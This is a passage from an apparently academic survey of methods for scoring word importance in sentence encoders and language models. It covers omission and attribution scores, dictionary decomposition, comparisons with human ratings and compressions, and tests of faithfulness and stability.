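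The example with the boat shows that redundancy alone can produce such a shift. We first delete "tiny", which has one of the two lowest omission scores. The omission score of "little" then rises from 0.051 to 0.501, while that of "boat" falls from 0.106 to 0.054. We therefore delete "boat" next, although it had the highest score in the full phrase. Only "little" remains, with a similarity of 0.894 to the full vector. Miscalibrated confidence cannot explain this result, because the encoder only adds vectors and produces no confidence score.

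Single deletions reveal some faults. One SQuAD question is about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was the least important word, and the model gave the same answer without it, even though the paragraph also mentions another team's practice site. Leave-one-out reveals this fault by giving the word a low score. Input reduction can also reveal faults that appear only after several deletions, which leave-one-out cannot.

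Without the gradient shortcut, reducing a 20-word sentence to one word takes 210 encodings, about as many as testing all pairs. But the procedure follows only one sequence of deletions, and an early choice between two nearly equal words can determine which one remains.

Feng and colleagues then trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average reduced length rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) uses input reduction to look for the causes of errors in BERT sentiment classifiers, and repeats the warning that the method needs meaningful confidence values for inputs the model has never seen. Similarly, an encoder's cosine similarities for fragments can't be assumed to be meaningful unless someone has checked them.

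### Attributing a similarity to pairs of words

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input, usually using derivatives, without deleting anything. For sentence encoders, the output of interest is often the similarity of two sentences, which depends on how words in one relate to words in the other. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) therefore score each pair of tokens, one from each sentence. A Siamese encoder encodes both texts with the same network so that their vectors can be compared.

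The idea is easiest to see with an encoder that adds fixed vectors and uses the dot product as its similarity. The dot product of two sums is the sum of the dot products of all pairs. Comparing "tiny little boat" with itself gives this matrix:

| | "tiny" | "little" | "boat" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tiny" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "little" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "boat" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 5, the similarity of (2, 1) with itself. The words' shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, very close to the Shapley values of 0.399, 0.399 and 0.202. The matrix also shows that "tiny" and "little" match each other, which a single number per word cannot show.

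A transformer doesn't simply add up its inputs, so Möller and colleagues extend integrated gradients, the method that Kurita and colleagues used, to pairs of sentences. The starting point, or reference, is a row of padding tokens as long as the sentence. At each step towards the real sentence they compute the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each dimension of the sentence vector responds to each dimension of each token's vector. Averaging these tables gives the integrated Jacobian J. The score for dimension i of sentence a and dimension j of sentence b is

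A(i, j) = (a − reference)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − reference)ⱼ

Adding the scores for all dimensions of two tokens gives one number per token pair. With enough steps, these numbers add up to the model's similarity score. In one example, the method correctly connects "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

Unlike omission scores, these pair scores can be positive or negative. In the encoder S-MPNet, 38% of the scores for layer 11 were negative, meaning that those pairs lowered the similarity. The researchers found that the highest scores tend to involve nouns and verbs. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but this share varied greatly between sentences. They needed at least 78% of all pairs to reproduce the similarity reliably, with a standard deviation below 5%, so a short list of matching words is rarely a full explanation.

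Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct because they add up to the prediction. But many different matrices have the same total, and the individual entries depend on the choice of reference. The method also has practical costs:

- It needs a dot product instead of the cosine, and a reference whose vector is exactly zero. Both changes require further training, which lowered S-MPNet's rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.876 to 0.859. The explanation then applies to the retrained encoder.
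- Explaining layer 9 took only 50 steps for an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000, and the scores for earlier layers had not settled after 2,500. Researchers therefore often stop at a late layer, where a token's vector already contains information from other words.

#### Encoders without retraining

A second paper, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024), made the method work with the cosine, which reduced the loss from retraining to 0.003. It also proposed an approximation that requires no retraining. The matrix from this approximation adds up to roughly the similarity plus 1, because the two padding references are nearly identical and so have a similarity close to 1. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.7, more than half of the total of 1.7 comes from the references, and nobody can tell how that part is distributed among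 the token pairs.

The researchers compared exact and approximate scores from two encoders with the same training to find out how much this matters. For sentence pairs with similarity above 0.5, the overlap between the exact and approximate lists of the top ten token pairs was 0.83 in layer 11 and 0.60 in layer 8, where 1 means identical lists. The rank correlation over all token pairs was only 0.40 in layer 9. For very dissimilar sentences, the approximate scores did not agree with the exact ones. So the approximation is most useful for finding the strongest matches between similar sentences, in layers close to the output.

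#### The XPLAINSIM toolkit

*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) includes the approximate method in XPLAINSIM, a free Python package. The raw matrices tend to be rather flat, so the package can reduce them to clear links between words. One option keeps a link only if each word is the other's strongest match. The other finds the best overall assignment of one sentence's words to the other's, favoring pairs with high attributions.

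They tested these links on English sentences and their translations into ten languages. With the encoder multilingual-e5-base, the optimal assignment scored 0.64 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.25 for linking words by position alone.

A second test covered stop words, a standard list of very common words, most of them function words. In an encoder trained for search, 97.6% of the attributions to stop words in the retrieved passages lay between −0.05 and 0.05, while attributions to content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. Opitz and colleagues conclude that the encoder has learned to ignore stop words, which agrees with Kurita and colleagues' finding that contrastive training favours informative words. But many content words also had attributions close to zero. The list also includes "not" and "only", and a result for the whole list doesn't show that the encoder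 can safely ignore those two words.

The package also has a "space shaping" module, which trains an encoder so that separate groups of dimensions represent aspects the user has chosen, such as the people and places a text mentions. Each group then has its own similarity score, with no extra computation after training. Another module converts both sentences into graphs of who does what to whom and compares the graphs. "Barack Obama holds a talk" and "Hillary Clinton holds a talk" match completely in what is held but only partly in the names. The graph comparison explains how the two sentences differ, but it doesn't explain why an existing encoder gives them similar vectors.

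Opitz and colleagues warn that the attributions take too much computation for long texts. Shapley values are on their list of future additions.

### Splitting the sentence vector into features

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) divides credit for a sentence vector among features instead of words. It uses dictionary learning, which finds a set of directions, called atoms, such that each token's vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few atoms. Training also requires the weights to predict each token's part of speech and grammatical role. The best dictionary for the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 64 atoms. One responds mainly to adjectives that modify nouns, and another to numbers.

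If an encoder averages its token vectors, the sentence vector s is a sum of the same atoms, each with its average weight over the tokens. The contribution of atom k is

contribution(k) = average weight of k × (direction of k · s)

An atom's contribution is high if the sentence uses the atom a lot and the atom points the same way as the sentence vector. Suppose the boat example has one atom for smallness, (1, 0), and one for boats, (0, 1). Their contributions, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.8 and 0.2. The two synonyms no longer mask each other's importance, because they share an atom.

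Tehenan and colleagues applied this to 20,000 English sentences. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, nouns, verbs and proper names contributed most to the sentence vectors, and punctuation contributed far less. Among grammatical roles, the root, subjects and objects contributed most. These figures are totals for each class, so they tend to be higher for frequent classes and can't be compared directly with average omission scores per word. The researchers argue that the root's large contribution supports theories that place the core of a sentence's meaning there. A simpler explanation is that the root is usually the main verb.

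Many of the atoms match grammatical labels, which is unsurprising because training tied them to such labels. Atoms learned without labels would be better evidence that the encoder itself organises its vectors by grammar.

Learning the dictionaries for three encoders took a day and a half on one high-end graphics processor. Once a dictionary exists, explaining another sentence takes little computation. But the method starts from the finished token vectors and doesn't trace their content back to the input. If the vector of "the" contains information about the boat, the decomposition can reveal it, but finding out which word it came from requires changing the input.

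## Whether the scores match human judgement and model behaviour

Depending on what word-importance scores are for, researchers may want them to match people's ratings, faithfully reflect what the encoder computes, or help with a task such as shortening a text. These goals can conflict. If an encoder depends heavily on full stops, a faithful score for the full stop is high, but readers would disagree with it and a summary based on it would be poor.

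### One similarity, two readings

Deleting "The" from a sentence leaves GEM's representation with a similarity of 0.998 to the original (an omission score of 0.002). *Parameter-free Sentence Embedding via Orthogonal Basis* treats this as evidence that the encoder is robust, but it can also count as evidence that the word is unimportant. The score alone can't establish both, because we must already know that the word is unimportant to call the encoder robust, and already trust the encoder to call the word unimportant to the sentence's meaning.

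The two readings also differ in which results need explaining. Deleting "the" from "Someone is sitting on the blanket" gave a similarity of 0.981, or an omission score of 0.019. Someone interested in robustness can treat the two results as equivalent because both similarities are high, but someone interested in importance has to explain why "the" scores almost ten times as high in one sentence as in the other.

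A researcher could compare deleting a word with a one-token edit that preserves the sentence's meaning. Keuren and colleagues used a similar control when they compared added negations with added articles, making sure that both edits changed the same number of tokens. If deleting the word moves the vector no further than the meaning-preserving edit does, it is hard to tell whether the word's score reflects more than a change in surface form. However, deciding which edits preserve the meaning requires human judgement.

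### Asking people to imagine a missing word

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018), in *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts*, collected human judgements of word importance to improve the evaluation of automatic captions for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. The usual error rate counts all wrong words equally, although some errors harm the message much more than others.

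Two annotators scored each word in transcripts of telephone conversations by imagining a blank in its place and judging how much harder the speaker's turn would be to understand. Scores ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A score below 0.3 meant that a reader could easily do without the word, and a score of 0.6 or more meant that losing it would change the message significantly.

This is close to leave-one-out with a placeholder token, except that the annotators judged understanding and could use the earlier conversation, whereas an encoder normally receives only the sentence.

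Both annotators scored about 3,100 of the more than 25,000 tokens. Their agreement was 0.89 on the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 only if the scores are identical. If each annotator's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 and one annotator always scored 0.2 higher, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but the concordance would be 0.82.

Kafle and Huenerfauth then trained neural networks to predict the scores. The best one reached a concordance of 0.839 with the annotations, though the networks had more trouble with words of moderate importance. Because the networks learned from human scores, the result shows that those scores are predictable from the text, but not that omission scores, which involve no such training, would match them.

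#### Choosing only the most important words

Osuský, Javorský and Bojar (2024), in *InsBERT*, considered numerical scores too difficult for annotators and asked for rankings instead. Three non-native speakers of English read 50 passages of about 60 words each from news, literature, poetry, jokes and meeting transcripts. They ranked at most 10% of the words in each passage by how much information the passage would lose if the word were removed.

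The limit changed which words the annotators chose. In early trials without it, they tended to select the main nouns of subjects and objects, then the verbs connecting them. The researchers did not want this pattern, so they made the task more selective. Human judgements of word importance therefore depend on the instructions, and a score that matches one set of judgements may not match another.

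To compare two rankings, Osuský and colleagues used average overlap. Suppose one person ranks "dog, ball, park" and another ranks "dog, park, tree". Their top words agree completely (1), their top two share one word (1/2), and their top three share two (2/3). The average overlap is 0.72. The table also gives the share of passages in which two rankings had at least one or at least three selected words in common:

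| Ranking | Average overlap | At least one word | At least three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.061 | 54% | 1% |
| Paraphrase model | 0.114 | 78% | 8% |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.121 | 66% | 4% |
| Inference model | 0.150 | 90% | 22% |
| Best insertion model | 0.178 | 82% | 14% |
| Two annotators | 0.346 | 91% | 45% |

The insertion models are versions of BERT trained to detect words added to a text, based on the idea that an unimportant word looks more like an addition. The best model's ranking overlapped with the annotators' combined ranking about half as much as the annotators' rankings overlapped with each other. Osuský and colleagues did not test a deletion score, but adding one would be easy because the annotations are public.

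Agreement between annotators was much lower than in the telephone transcripts, probably in part because the task was different. Kafle and Huenerfauth's annotators scored every word, including many that are plainly unimportant, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Ranking only the top 10% requires choosing between important words, which is harder. Agreement also depended on the type of text, with an average overlap of 0.474 for jokes and 0.237 for poetry. When people disagree this much about poetry, a low match between an automatic score and one person's ranking is weak evidence about the score's quality.

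### Reading times as a substitute for ratings

Researchers can also measure a word's importance to readers by recording how long they look at it. *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) found that these fixations correlated with gradient-based saliency in language models, but not with attention weights. Saliency measures how much a model's output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues) found strong correlations for saliency in German, Dutch, English and Russian. It also found strong correlations for first-layer attention and for attention flow, which tracks attention across layers. Whether attention matches reading may therefore depend on the layer and on how researchers combine the weights.

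These correlations do not apply to omission scores, because slightly changing a word's vector is different from removing the word. Reading time is also an imperfect measure of importance. Kafle and Huenerfauth note that readers often skip short or predictable words. Yet omitting a short word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Substitution scores also tend to be low for predictable words, so a comparison with reading times could favour substitution over deletion even if deletion better reflected each word's contribution to the meaning.

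Preparing the data can remove the information needed to study function words. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) measures how readers look at each area of a text, and puts every stop word in the same area as the nearest other word. In "the black dog is running", "the" would share an area with "black", so its attention could not be measured separately. Such data can help test scores for content words, but not the contrast between content words and function words.

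### Comparing scores with shortened sentences

A shortened sentence also shows which words its writer thought important enough to keep. In *How do Words Contribute to Sentence Semantics?*, Yao, Jin and colleagues (2023) used such sentences to test a measure very close to the omission score. They masked one word at a time, computed the cosine distance between the vectors of the original and masked sentences, and divided each distance by the sentence's total so that the scores added up to 1.

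They used about 10,000 sentences and their compressions from a Google dataset, 1,500 from the British National Corpus (BNC), and 10,000 news sentences from Gigaword whose headlines contained only words from the sentence. Their measure, importance information gain, compares the scores with an even distribution. If people keep m of a sentence's N words and those words receive a share p of the total score, the measure simplifies to

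gain = (p − m/N) / (1 − m/N)

Suppose people keep 8 of 20 words. An even distribution gives those words 40% of the total, for a gain of 0. If they receive 55%, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. If they receive everything, the gain is 100%. (Yao and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but the gain is negative if the kept words receive less than an even distribution would give them.)

These are some of the results, in percent:

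| Source of the scores | Google | BNC | Gigaword | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 13.9 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Rules based on a parser | 18.7 | 19.8 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 10.2 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 15.9 |
| SBERT trained on questions and answers | 33.0 | 28.6 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Discourse model | 36.9 | 27.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
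| MPNet-All | 52.6 | 33.3 | 58.2 | 48.0 |

Yao and colleagues built the discourse model themselves by training BERT on 9.8 million pairs of sentences or clauses to predict how each pair is related, such as by contrast or result. They reasoned that these relations usually depend on a sentence's main point rather than its background information. MPNet-All was trained on more than a billion sentence pairs across 32 tasks.

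Models that scored high on sentence-similarity tests did not always have a high gain. Yao and colleagues note that SimCSE does better than MPNet-All on such tests but much worse on gain. Training data also affected how much weight a model gave to particular words. In a sentence about the South Dakota legislature looking for 22 college students, a model trained on natural language inference data put too much weight on numbers and dates. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because annotators created contradictions by changing only a number or a time.

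To validate the measure, three experts compared 100 pairs of score distributions and judged which one in each pair better described the words' contributions. The measure matched the majority's choice in 87 cases. This supports using it as a stand-in for human preference, but doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the encoders.

#### What raises the gain

The gain depends on how unequal the scores are, as well as on their order. Suppose people keep 10 words of a 20-word sentence. If each kept word scores 0.06 and each other word 0.04, the ranking is perfect but the gain is only 20%. Taking the square root of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1 would lower the gain to 10% without changing the order. Using angles instead of cosine distances has the same effect when the angles are small, because the distance grows with the square of the angle. BERT's gain of 1.0% could therefore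 come from a poor ranking or from very even scores.

Long and rare words may also have an advantage. If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Yao and colleagues mask each piece separately and add up the scores. A name split into four pieces therefore gets the sum of four scores, and headlines often keep names. A measure that uses only the ranking and masks each whole word once would show how much these two effects matter.

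Compression is still a good test for anyone who wants to shorten sentences. But people who write compressions must produce readable text, so they may keep an auxiliary that adds little meaning. They may also drop one of two synonyms, even if the encoder depends on what both express.

### Testing scores on another model

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, derived their scores directly from two networks trained on semantic tasks. One was trained to classify whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other to detect whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each network, they trained an interpreter to mask as many words as possible without changing the network's output. A word's score is the probability that the interpreter keeps it. Osuský and colleagues later included these scores in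 their comparison as the inference model and the paraphrase model.

The researchers tested the scores from the inference task on the paraphrase network by removing the lowest-scoring words from both sentences of each pair and measuring the network's accuracy. Its accuracy was 85.1% with all words present, and guessing would give 50%.

| Share of words removed from each sentence | Accuracy after removing low-scoring words | Accuracy after removing random words |
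|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| 30% | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| 80% | 67.0% | 52.0% |

Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the words in each sentence led to a loss of only 7.1 points. This is strong evidence that the inference scores identify words that are not needed for another semantic task. It is weaker evidence about the order of the highest-scoring words, because those words remain in the sentence until the end. The same kind of scores had an overlap of only 0.150 with human rankings of the top 10%.

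Content words scored higher than function words in both models. Words nearer the root of the syntactic tree also scored higher. In the inference model, the average score was 0.52 at the root, 0.36 one level below and 0.23 two levels below. But the correlation between a word's score and its depth was only −0.31, so many words didn't follow the pattern. The same word could also score high in one sentence and low in another.

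This test measures the scores' usefulness rather than their faithfulness to the model, and punctuation illustrates the difference. The paraphrase model gave punctuation unexpectedly high scores. Javorský and colleagues suggest that this is because some items in the training data contain two sentences, and such an item is a paraphrase only if its counterpart also has two. If the model does use punctuation to check for this, a faithful score should be high. But these scores would probably do worse on the inference task, where checking for a second sentence doesn't help.

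### Why a deletion test partly confirms itself

Researchers often test faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes a lot. For omission scores, the result of the first deletion is fixed by definition, because a word's score is the distance the sentence vector moves when that word is deleted.

Deleting several words at once adds information, for example about redundancy, but it repeats any errors that come from deletion itself. Suppose an encoder moves a sentence's vector by a cosine distance of 0.05 whenever the finite verb is missing, whatever that verb means. "Is" then gets a high score in "the black dog is running", and every test that deletes "is" seems to confirm its importance. Replacing "is" with "was" might show that the encoder barely uses the word's meaning. The same circularity explains why, in the experiments by Pham and colleagues,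 deletion and substitution each did better on the test that used its own method.

Training a new classifier without the highest-scoring words, as Pham and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem. Hooker and colleagues proposed this method for images in 2019 and called it remove and retrain (ROAR). For text, the researcher removes the selected words from both the training and test texts, retrains the model, and repeats this with larger shares of the words. The researcher then compares the results with those from removing randomly selected words.

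If accuracy falls much further than it does when random words are deleted, the selected words contained information that the rest of the text could not replace. The new model was trained on incomplete texts, so unfamiliar input is no longer a likely explanation for its errors.

However, retraining tests whether a new classifier can do without the deleted words, not whether the original classifier relied on them. Suppose a classifier relies on "tiny" and ignores "little" in "a tiny little boat". If we remove "tiny" and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "little" and be just as accurate. "Tiny" then appears unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the correct label. If the scores select adjectives for deletion in positive reviews and nouns in negative ones, a new classifier can learn to recognise positive reviews by their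 missing adjectives.

Applying the method to sentence encoders is harder still. Many have no single task on which to measure accuracy, and a retrained encoder can arrange its vectors differently, which would make the cosine between an old vector and a new one meaningless. A researcher could compare how well the two encoders perform at search or classification, but this would measure only how useful the removed words are for that task.

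Another way to avoid the circularity is to use sentences where we already know which word matters most. The agreement test for value zeroing does this with sentences in which one word alone determines the correct form of another. This works for grammar, but few sentences have an equally clear answer for meaning.

### Whether the top word stays the same

A company that highlights the word behind a decision would want the same word highlighted if there were a typo elsewhere in the text. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for leave-one-out scores based on the probability of the predicted class. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with four larger language models on news topics and on film reviews of two lengths.

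They altered 200 texts per dataset in several ways, including typos, deleted words, local changes in word order, synonyms, and translation into German and back. Most of these edits affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the most important word changed:

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the predicted label stayed the same |
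|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 |

In the two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, the top word changed almost half the time, even when the decision did not. Deleting words led to a flip rate of 0.834 in the encoders and 0.198 in the language models, while local changes in word order led to rates of 0.692 and 0.221. Synonyms and back-translation led to rates of at most 0.030 in both groups. The top five words were also more stable in the language models, where their overlap before and after the edits was at least 0.849, compared with 0.616 for BERT and 0.604 for RoBERTa.

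Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the encoders and not from leave-one-out. As evidence, they report that LIME, another explanation method, was even less stable than leave-one-out on 180 tests with BERT (0.744 compared with 0.589). But the smallest language model is more than fifty times the size of either encoder, so the effects of size and architecture are hard to separate.

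Some of the flips may also come from how the researchers counted them. Their printed formula compares the positions of the top words, not the words themselves. If the software did the same, deleting a word before the top word would change the top word's position and count as a flip, even if the same word stayed on top. Other flips are unavoidable, because the edits delete about 12% of the words on average and will sometimes delete the top word.

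The language models' stability may also be an artifact of tied scores. If a model remains completely certain after every deletion, all words score zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule. If that rule chooses the leftmost word, for example, the first word would rank highest both before and after the edit. Their analysis of cases with an unchanged label doesn't rule this out. Reporting how often the scores tie would help test this explanation.

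A stable score isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that always selects the first word is perfectly stable but explains nothing. An unstable score can be correct, because a small edit may change which words the model uses. These results concern class probabilities, so the flip rates for omission scores could be quite different. A researcher could measure them by making harmless edits and checking whether the remaining words keep the same order of importance.

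### From a shift to a change in behaviour

Deleting a word can change a model's next-word probabilities a lot without changing which word is most likely. Jiang and colleagues therefore count a word as a pivot word only if deleting it changes both the probabilities by a large amount and the most likely next word. The word that the model actually wrote must also be the most likely one either before or after the deletion.

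The size of the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not reliably show whether deleting a word changes a model's answer. Suppose a model always chooses the most likely word, and gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "perhaps" 40%. After a deletion, "yes" still has 60%, but the other 40% has moved to "no". The divergence is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the model still writes "yes". Now suppose that, for another sentence, a deletion changes the probabilities from 41% for "yes" and 40% for "no" to 40% for "yes" and 41% for "no". The divergence is below 0.0001, but the answer changes.

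The condition fits models that always choose the most likely word. If a model samples its next word from the probabilities, moving 40% from "perhaps" to "no" also changes its behaviour, because it will write different words in many runs.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the models whether deleting each pivot word would change the next word. Such answers are a poor substitute for testing a model's behaviour. Depending on the dataset, the answer was wrongly "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of the pivot words with Qwen models, and for 10.7% to 46.4% with Gemma models.

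They also tried to improve the models' reasoning by suppressing one word of the prompt. For each word, they measured how much deleting it changed the probability of the whole response. From the most influential words, they selected the first that the model labelled irrelevant, set its stored key and value vectors to zero, and generated the response again. Zeroing the vectors kept the other words in their original positions. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by up to 8.9 percentage points.

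Choosing the most influential word without querying the model worked less well, because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. High influence doesn't show whether a word helps or harms. The researchers also caution that the gains don't prove the suppressed words are irrelevant in meaning.

#### When a moved sentence vector matters

A sentence vector affects behaviour only through the system that uses it. The connection is closest in a search system that ranks documents by their cosine similarity to a query. If all vectors have length 1, deleting a query word with omission score o moves the query vector by √(2o). The difference between two documents' similarities to the query can then change by at most

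√(2o) × ‖d₁ − d₂‖

where d₁ and d₂ are the document vectors. Suppose the two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other, so that the distance between them is 0.447. A word with an omission score of 0.002 can change the difference by at most 0.028, and a word with a score of 0.04 by at most 0.126. If the leading document is ahead by more than that, deleting the word cannot reverse their order. If it is ahead by less, the result depends on the direction in which the query vector moves.

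Deleting a word with a low omission score can still change a classifier's decision, because the classifier may give a large weight to a dimension that barely affects the cosine. To check this, a researcher can run the classifier on the sentence vectors from before and after the deletion and record whether the label changes. This takes little extra computation because the vectors already exist. If deleting high-scoring words changes the label no more often than deleting low-scoring ones, omission scores are a poor guide to that classifier's decisions.
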